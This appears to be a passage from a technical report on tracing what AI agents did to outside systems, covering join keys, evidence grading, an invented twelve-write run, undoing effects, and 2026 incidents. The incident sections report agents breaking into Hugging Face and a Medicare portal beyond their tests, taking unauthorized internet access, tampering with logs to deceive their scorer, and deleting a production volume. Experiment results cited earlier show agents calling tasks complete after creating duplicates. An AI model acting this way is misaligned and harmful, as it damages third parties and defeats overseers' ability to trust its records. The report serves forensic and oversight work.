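A key helps only if the service tracks it. In the main experiment by Sah and colleagues, a service made a change but its reply was lost. Adding keys to every write only reduced the share of trials with duplicate effects from 53% to 45%, because three of the 12 test workflows used a service that tracked keys. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, simulated services that accepted a key on every write. Agents then attached keys in 98% of test episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

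A credential issued for one run ranks lower because it can't show which of the run's requests produced an entry. But it is the most useful key for step 5 because the investigator can search for it without starting from a recorded request. A shared credential doesn't work for this because someone else may have used it. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. A person may have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth.

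On AWS, the temporary credential's access key identifier can serve as this join key, but the field may be blank for security reasons, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. It is therefore safest for an administrator to also require a source identity, which CloudTrail continues to record if the agent uses one role to take on another.

Matching records by time and endpoint needs the least preparation but is the least reliable method. CloudTrail's timestamp records when the request finished, on AWS's clock, while a host may log when the request left. A 40-second call would then produce timestamps 40 seconds apart even with perfect clocks. The order of entries doesn't help either, because AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* says that log files list events in no specific order. Matching the text as well as the time improves reliability, but Bao and colleagues point out that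 similar text can only approximate a resource's identity.

### Grading the links

Some links will be near certain and others guesses, so the list needs to show which is which. ExecWeave gives each finding a letter:

| Grade | Evidence in ExecWeave |
|---|---|
| A | A recorded system call that ExecWeave attributes to a process and marks as causal |
| B | A process seen in a periodic snapshot, also marked as causal |
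| C | An observation tied only to the session, or a link explicitly marked as non-causal |
| D | An inference or a heuristic match |
| U | Missing support, or evidence that ExecWeave can't classify |

A finding takes the weakest grade of the links that support it. Wong and Chen stress that the letter grades aren't probabilities and don't measure how serious an action was, so a harmless read can have grade A and a disastrous deletion grade D.

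ExecWeave's rules also treat the link between two records that share an exact request identifier as exact but non-causal, which makes it a C. If the host recorded the agent's connection at grade A and a request identifier links it to a service's log entry, the finding as a whole gets a C. A match based on time gets a D. Grades A and B therefore describe only what happened on the host, and a remote effect can get at most a C. Writing the join key next to the grade is useful because a C can cover several kinds of match.

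### When exactly one candidate remains

When ExecWeave has to infer which process ran a command, it draws a link only if exactly one compatible process remains. It calculates a score between 0.80 and 0.95 for each link it draws, but never uses the score to choose between candidates.

Wong and Chen built this rule for commands and processes, and they haven't tested it for matching requests to entries in a service's log. The time window also needs adapting. For a request with a reply, it can run from when the request is sent to when the reply arrives, with some allowance for clock error. A request that timed out has no reply to mark the end of the window.

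ExecWeave was tested for wrong links with negative controls, which used artificial event streams with known answers. It abstained from linking when there were several candidate processes, but it could choose the wrong process when that was the only candidate and the true one was missing. A variant that always chose the nearest process made false links where ExecWeave abstained. A simpler rule that compared only program paths did as well as the full method. These results support abstaining when there are several candidates, but they don't show that ExecWeave's more elaborate matching is worthwhile, and they don't provide an error rate for real runs.

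The same mistake can happen with a service's log. Suppose the agent deletes a volume at 14:05:22, but the log has no entry for that deletion. A colleague's script deletes another volume at 14:05:23, and the investigator can match records only by time and endpoint. The log contains one candidate, so the rule links the agent to the colleague's deletion. If the log also contained the agent's entry, the investigator would have two candidates and would abstain.

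A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the quality of the log. Let p be the chance that the log lacks the true entry, and q the chance that one similar entry by somebody else falls within the window. If the two are independent and there is never more than one such impostor, the share of links that are false is:

`pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))`

With p at 5% and q at 10%, about one link in 170 is false. With p at 20% and q at 30%, about one in ten is. If the agent's entries never reached the log, p is 100% and every link is false. Heavy traffic can make both missing entries and similar entries more likely, which may raise the share of false links.

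### A run with 41 requests

In a second invented run on host A, the agent's request log contains 41 requests to services (31 reads and 10 writes), not counting its exchanges with the model. The host graph shows nine connections to these services, and each matches at least one request in the log. The graph also shows a connection to the model's provider.

The operator issued separate credentials for this run wherever a service allowed it. The model's provider also runs a code-hosting tool for the agent, and the operator gave that tool the run's code-hosting credential.

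Eight writes match entries in the services' logs. Another timed out and has no entry, and one went to a text-messaging service that offers no log. The investigator then searches the services' logs for the run's credentials and finds two writes that aren't in the request log. Both came from the model provider's network address, and the agent's log has two calls to the hosted tool at about the same times.

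| | Write | Best join key | Status | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 40 toner cartridges from the service on host B | Order number | Matched | C |
| 2 | Create a server at the cloud provider | Credential plus time | Matched | D |
| 3 | Point the company's shop address at that server | Request identifier | Matched | C |
| 4 | Delete a storage volume | Volume identifier | Matched | C |
| 5 | Open issue 112 at the code-hosting service | Issue number | Matched | C |
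| 6 | Replace the text of issue 97 | Request identifier | Matched | C |
| 7 | Charge a customer €600 | Charge identifier | Matched | C |
| 8 | Change that customer's billing address | Request identifier | Matched | C |
| 9 | Charge another customer €250 | Idempotency key, no entry found | Unconfirmed | U |
| 10 | Send a text message to a supplier | None | Unconfirmed | U |
| 11 | Comment on issue 97 | Credential | Unseen by the host | C |
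| 12 | Make a private code repository public | Credential | Unseen by the host | C |

Write 2 has a D because the recorder cut off the reply, which contained the new server's identifier. The provider's log shows one server created under the run's credential in the right few seconds, so the investigator inferred the match. The C for writes 11 and 12 applies to their link with the run. Linking each to a particular tool call relies on timing and would get a D.

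The request log and the services' logs each have ten writes, but only eight writes appear in both, so there are 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 candidate effects. Comparing only the totals would not reveal the mismatch.

| Record used alone | What it shows | What the investigator would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Host A's graph | Nine connections to services | What any write did, and any separate trace of writes 11 and 12 |
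| Request log | Writes 1 to 10 | Writes 11 and 12 |
| Services' audit logs | Writes 1 to 8, 11 and 12 | Writes 9 and 10 |

The request log doesn't show that a private repository was made public, perhaps the change with the worst consequences, even though the log accounts for every connection to these services. The tool's traffic came from the model provider's machines, so a better recorder on host A would still have missed the request.

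The credential alone doesn't prove that the hosted tool made writes 11 and 12, because anyone who had copied it could have produced entries with the same account name. The provider's network address and the agent's log make the tool the likely source. When an outside company uses AWS's temporary delegated access, AWS provides clearer evidence by recording that company's account number in the `invokedByDelegate` field.

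### An unmatched write may still have happened

The €250 charge has no log entry, but it can't be ruled out, because the payment company may have made the charge without logging it yet or may still be processing the request. The messaging service keeps no log, so the lack of an entry for the text message is no evidence either way. If the service returned a success code, the message was probably sent.

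Li tested agents in a sandbox where timed-out requests could take effect later. The better models searched for the effect, found nothing and sent the request again. They created a duplicate in 56% of these episodes because the original request was still in progress. An investigator makes the same error by treating an empty search as proof that a request failed.

Waiting can settle the question only if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. If the payment company guaranteed processing within 10 minutes and new entries took at most five more to appear, an empty search after 15 minutes would be good evidence that no charge had occurred. Li notes that few services publish such a limit. Without one, asking the company to look up the idempotency key is better. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises a client to retry with the same key within 24 hours, but that advice is for a client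 that still wants the payment to go through.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, distinguish an accurate answer from a final one. A service can correctly report that no charge exists at 14:10 and then complete the old request at 14:11. The list should therefore include the time of each search. CloudTrail searches are also worth repeating later because AWS can add delayed entries and correct existing ones, marking both with an `addendum` field.

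A matched write can also have more effects than expected. Li included faults in which the network delivered one request twice while the agent received an ordinary success reply. The better models produced duplicates in 74% of these episodes. Across all the tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something. If the payment company's log showed two €600 charges, the investigator would find the second in step 5, provided they didn't stop after the first match.

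### Whether twelve is the whole list

Zhao proposes three verdicts for a claim about an agent: supported, contradicted and undecidable. Each claim needs a stated scope, a list of the records that would settle it and the names of those who write the records. The scheme suits this run because claims about the run get different verdicts.

Write 12 alone contradicts the claim "The request log contains every write", assuming the hosted tool made that write. The claim "These twelve are all the writes" is undecidable because the messaging service has no log, and the agent could have sent a second message by a route that the recorder missed. Zhao would have the investigator name the missing record along with the verdict. In this case, the missing record is a list of sent messages, which the service may be able to supply on request.

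Nobody can tell from the request log alone whether it is complete. Two runs could leave identical logs even if, in one of them, the agent made an extra change that the recorder missed. Digital signatures don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment in which a chain of hashes over an agent program's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program caught all 28. Zhao's own scheme rests on a formal argument and an invented case, so its practical error rate is unknown.

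The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the services recorded ten writes under the run's credentials, two more writes are unconfirmed, and there may be others. The claim doesn't cover later work that the writes triggered under other accounts.

### What it takes to reverse each effect

Sah and colleagues sort effects into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A compensating call is a new action that offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. Both actions stay in the history because, as Li points out, a double charge still happened even if it was later refunded.

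| | What the investigator needs to undo it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order number and a cancellation call | Goods that have already shipped |
| 2 | Server identifier and a deletion call | The bill for the time it ran |
| 3 | Name of the address record and its earlier value | Visits that already went to the new server |
| 4 | Volume identifier and a restore call, or a backup | Any data that the backup lacks |
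| 5 | Issue number and a deletion call | Notification emails |
| 6 | Issue number and the earlier text | Copies of the new text that people received |
| 7 | Charge identifier and a refund call | The original charge in the customer's history |
| 8 | Customer identifier and the earlier address | Anything already sent to the new address |
| 9 | Proof that the charge exists, then its identifier and a refund call | The original charge, if it happened |
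| 10 | Nothing can undo it, though a correction may help | The message |
| 11 | Comment identifier and a deletion call | Notification emails |
| 12 | Repository identifier and its earlier setting | Copies made while it was public |

Write 10 is irreversible if the message went out, and no one can take back the emails or the repository copies. Write 4 is irreversible if the provider's recovery period has passed and no one has a backup.

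Four of the writes (3, 6, 8 and 12) replaced a value, so undoing them requires the old one. Some services supply it; according to Stripe's *The Event object*, the record of an update includes the changed fields and their previous values. Where a service doesn't, the 31 reads may help. If the agent looked up the shop's address record before changing it, the recorded reply contains the old address. That is a reason to keep the replies to reads as well as writes, even though doing so stores more private data.

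Somebody may have changed the value again since the run. If the customer corrected the billing address on Tuesday, restoring Monday's address would cause a new error. The investigator should first check that the current value is still the one the agent wrote.

The order of reversal also matters, because the shop's address points at the server from write 2 and deleting that server first would take the shop offline. The investigator should restore the address record before deleting the server. Zhu and colleagues similarly restrict undoing a step while another step still depends on it. Because the server's identifier comes from a grade D match, it is worth comparing the server's size and settings with the agent's request before deleting it.

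Each compensating call is itself a write and can fail or time out. If the refund of the €600 charge times out, the investigator must also find out whether the refund went through. The refund should have its own idempotency key and credential, so that investigators can tell it apart from the original run in the logs.

Few agent systems prepare for any of this. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)* proposes attaching a compensating action to each call that changes something, but acknowledges that some calls have none. *Tracking State Footprints (2026)* proposes that services accept one identifier for a whole task, pass it to the services they call and reverse everything done under it. That would remove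 much of the matching work, but the services would have to be redesigned.

*NaSh (2025)* suggests a smaller change, in which each reply would include instructions for undoing the call and the deadline for doing so. Operators can already keep a similar record by saving the object's identifier, its earlier value and the recovery deadline with every write. If the cloud provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, as Railway now does, the investigator should restore the volume before doing anything that can wait.

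## How agents' effects on outside systems were traced in 2026 incidents

Several investigations in 2026 had to establish what an AI agent had done to someone else's systems. They differed most in where the first evidence came from. In one case, the affected company noticed an intrusion but couldn't tell whose agent was responsible. In another, the affected agency noticed nothing, and the agent's operator found the evidence in its own archives almost two months later.

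### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems that run it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure came out on 16 July, so Hugging Face knew of the intrusion within five days of its start. It didn't know that a research model OpenAI had never meant to release was mainly responsible. It suggested that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards broken, or a freely downloadable model that had none.

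OpenAI had its own warnings, but for weeks it didn't connect them with Hugging Face.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that somebody has taken over a shared internal service | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break in |
| 16 July | | The company discloses an attack by an unknown agent |
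| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A new alert reports odd activity on internal systems | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and get in touch | Staff recognise two of the credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

The 19 July alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own machines that, according to OpenAI, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore found the right answer while investigating a different problem, and it isn't clear when it would have found it otherwise.

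Three matching details connected the investigations: a set of credentials, a storage account and a server hostname. The agents had stored files in an account at an outside storage service, and those files included credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. OpenAI treats the shared credentials as a sign that a common cause is possible, and the other two matches as further support. That caution seems right, since two intruders can steal the same credential, but all three matches together are much harder to explain by coincidence.

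Hugging Face learned nine days after the break-in began whose agents had attacked it. The public found out a day later, five days after the first disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

### Evidence on other people's machines

Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or roughly 163 an hour. It starts two days before OpenAI's date for the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations elsewhere.

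Most of that detail came from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that belonged to neither company. The agents had been working from it, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs while stopping the attack, then matched them with records from its own platform. OpenAI's best lead, the stored credentials, also came from a third-party service. An investigator who considered only the agent's host and the damaged system would have missed both. An investigation should cover any outside machine or account the agent worked from, and it's worth asking the owners early to preserve their logs.

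The record is still incomplete. Hugging Face describes the 17,600 actions as the ones it could recover, so there may have been more. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face deciphered most, but not all, of them. The July disclosure had left open whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The timeline showed that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the hacking test, though the agents also read some operational data about search queries.

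The log was too large to read by hand in the time available, so Hugging Face used language models. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

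Containing an attack can also destroy evidence. Both companies rebuilt compromised machines, and a rebuild erases any record that hasn't been copied elsewhere. OpenAI had saved the storage of its shared internal service when it took the service offline on 5 July.

### Why the agents' hosts weren't enough

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that they spent six days at OpenAI. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant.

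The agents coordinated through a message board that they had set up on a shared internal service. Even if every sandbox had kept a perfect provenance graph, an agent in one sandbox could have acted on information that an agent in another had posted, and the two graphs would have met only at the shared service. An ancestor query through the service could return hundreds of agents, just as a query through the order service on host B returns all its clients. To find out which message led to which action, the investigator would need the text of the messages.

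Investigators also need to check the agents' own transcripts. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to deceive the program that scored their test. A secondary account, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that 7% of the examined transcripts were spoofed. If that figure is right, anyone working from transcripts alone would have relied partly on false entries.

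Better records wouldn't have helped in every case, because OpenAI didn't use some of the records it had. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated test wrote a file to a repository on Hugging Face. The write appears in the log of a service through which some of OpenAI's tests reached the internet, and OpenAI calls it the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing a file to an outside platform. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts such episodes among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

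OpenAI now has software that monitors its agents' reasoning and actions as they run. The company says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a retrospective estimate, but it is consistent with the earlier warnings that went unused.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

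| Australian Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team writes up the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
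| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident |

The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, partly because it went to an address the public uses to report security problems.

Press reports date the access to 18 June and the discovery to 11 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the email 84 days after the access. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation for the 30-day delay, "validating and investigating the facts".

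The count of 84 days appears to mix time zones. The agent got in on 18 June UTC, which was already 19 June in Canberra, and the email arrived on 10 September in Canberra, which was still 9 September UTC. About 83 days passed. The one-day difference doesn't affect the complaint, but an investigator who searched the portal's logs for 18 June in local time would find nothing.

OpenAI found the access by reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. When the story broke in September, TechRadar reported that nobody outside knew what the agent had written; OpenAI has now answered that in its email. The test file would also be a good join key. If Services Australia had the file's name and creation time, it could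 check OpenAI's account by looking for the file on the server or in a backup.

The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. That shows an intruder could have got in that way, but not what this agent did there.

OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records, but the review could only cover what the agent's runs recorded. ITPro reports that the portal doesn't hold individual patients' data, which is stronger evidence that no records leaked because it doesn't depend on complete logs.

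The number of other sites affected is less certain. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives the September count as at least four Australian government sites. After the government reviewed the case in November, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* put the number at three. The figures may measure different things. For example, only a count that included failed attempts would cover the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent tried and failed to get non-public data before it turned to the Medicare portal.

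It also isn't clear why the government's systems missed the intrusion. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine this, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In November his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time. The government hadn't yet said how long companies would have, according to HeadTopics.

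### Reading the records sooner

OpenAI reported a later case much faster. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. According to Infobae, he said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. He presumably meant 48 hours from the alarm, whereas the 83 days run from the access itself, so the closer comparison is with the 30 days from discovery to email in the Medicare case.

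In both incidents, the evidence came from OpenAI's side. The main change was that software checked the agents' activity as it happened, instead of people reviewing it weeks later.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure date doesn't show when each organisation learned of its own breach. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that after the Hugging Face attack the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no cases like OpenAI's on Australian sites. Infobae's account of his evidence doesn't link that review to the three breaches.

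Finding nothing in a search of that size is reassuring, but the search covers only activity that the logs recorded and the reviewers' method could recognise. OpenAI had records of the Medicare access for weeks before anyone looked for it.

### An ordinary deletion

In spring 2026, an agent known to belong to PocketOS deleted the company's production volume. The curl command it ran was enough to identify the request without help from Railway, the cloud provider.

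The command couldn't show whether the data still existed. Customers couldn't undo such a deletion at the time, and an investigator who relied on that fact and the command would have recorded a permanent loss. That would have been wrong, because Railway later recovered the data. Only the provider could check what remained on its storage, so it is worth asking the provider before marking a deletion as irreversible.

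### Were the operator's records enough?

In these incidents, the records on the agent's side were mostly transcripts, command logs and network logs. No host provenance graph appears in the public accounts, so they aren't evidence of how well one would have worked. They can still be used to compare what the agent's operator could learn alone with what it could learn only from other parties' records.

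| Case | When | What exposed it | How long the affected party waited | Were the operator's records enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security alerts | Up to 5 days to detect it, 9 to learn whose agents were responsible | No, the match needed records from both companies and from outside services |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI's review of old runs | About 83 days | Enough to discover the access, but not to confirm its full extent |
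| New South Wales | By October | OpenAI's live monitoring | 48 hours, by OpenAI's account | Enough to discover the access |
| PocketOS | Spring | The agent's command | No outside party had to report it | Enough to identify the deletion, but not to show that the data was recoverable |

The Hugging Face case is the best support for the claim that records on the agent's side are insufficient, but it is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI might have made the connection sooner if it had followed up its earlier alerts. The two Australian cases are evidence against the claim as far as discovery goes. In the Medicare case, the monitoring that failed was the affected party's.

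*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a criminal campaign in which a human attacker directed AI agents. Researchers recovered logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions from the machine where the agents had run. The logs included the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning. Together with other files from the attack, they detailed breaches of at least 14 companies. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* attributes the findings to OpenAnalysis.

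The investigators learned of many effects on other people's systems from the agents' session logs. The count of fourteen companies is a minimum, because the logs can't rule out a fifteenth. The logs can also contain an agent's mistaken report that an attack succeeded, so investigators would still need each company's own records to confirm what the attacker took.

Some of the official accounts are hard to judge because they don't name the records behind particular findings. OpenAI lists events in the Hugging Face attack to the minute, but most of its entries for 9 to 11 July don't identify the log they came from, so readers can't tell which of them OpenAI could have established alone and which depended on Hugging Face. In the Medicare case, Information Age's timeline up to 15 September doesn't mention any Services Australia log showing the agent's access. The agency could use such a log to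 test OpenAI's description of what the agent read and wrote. Without one, the description rests largely on the records of OpenAI, whose agent broke in.
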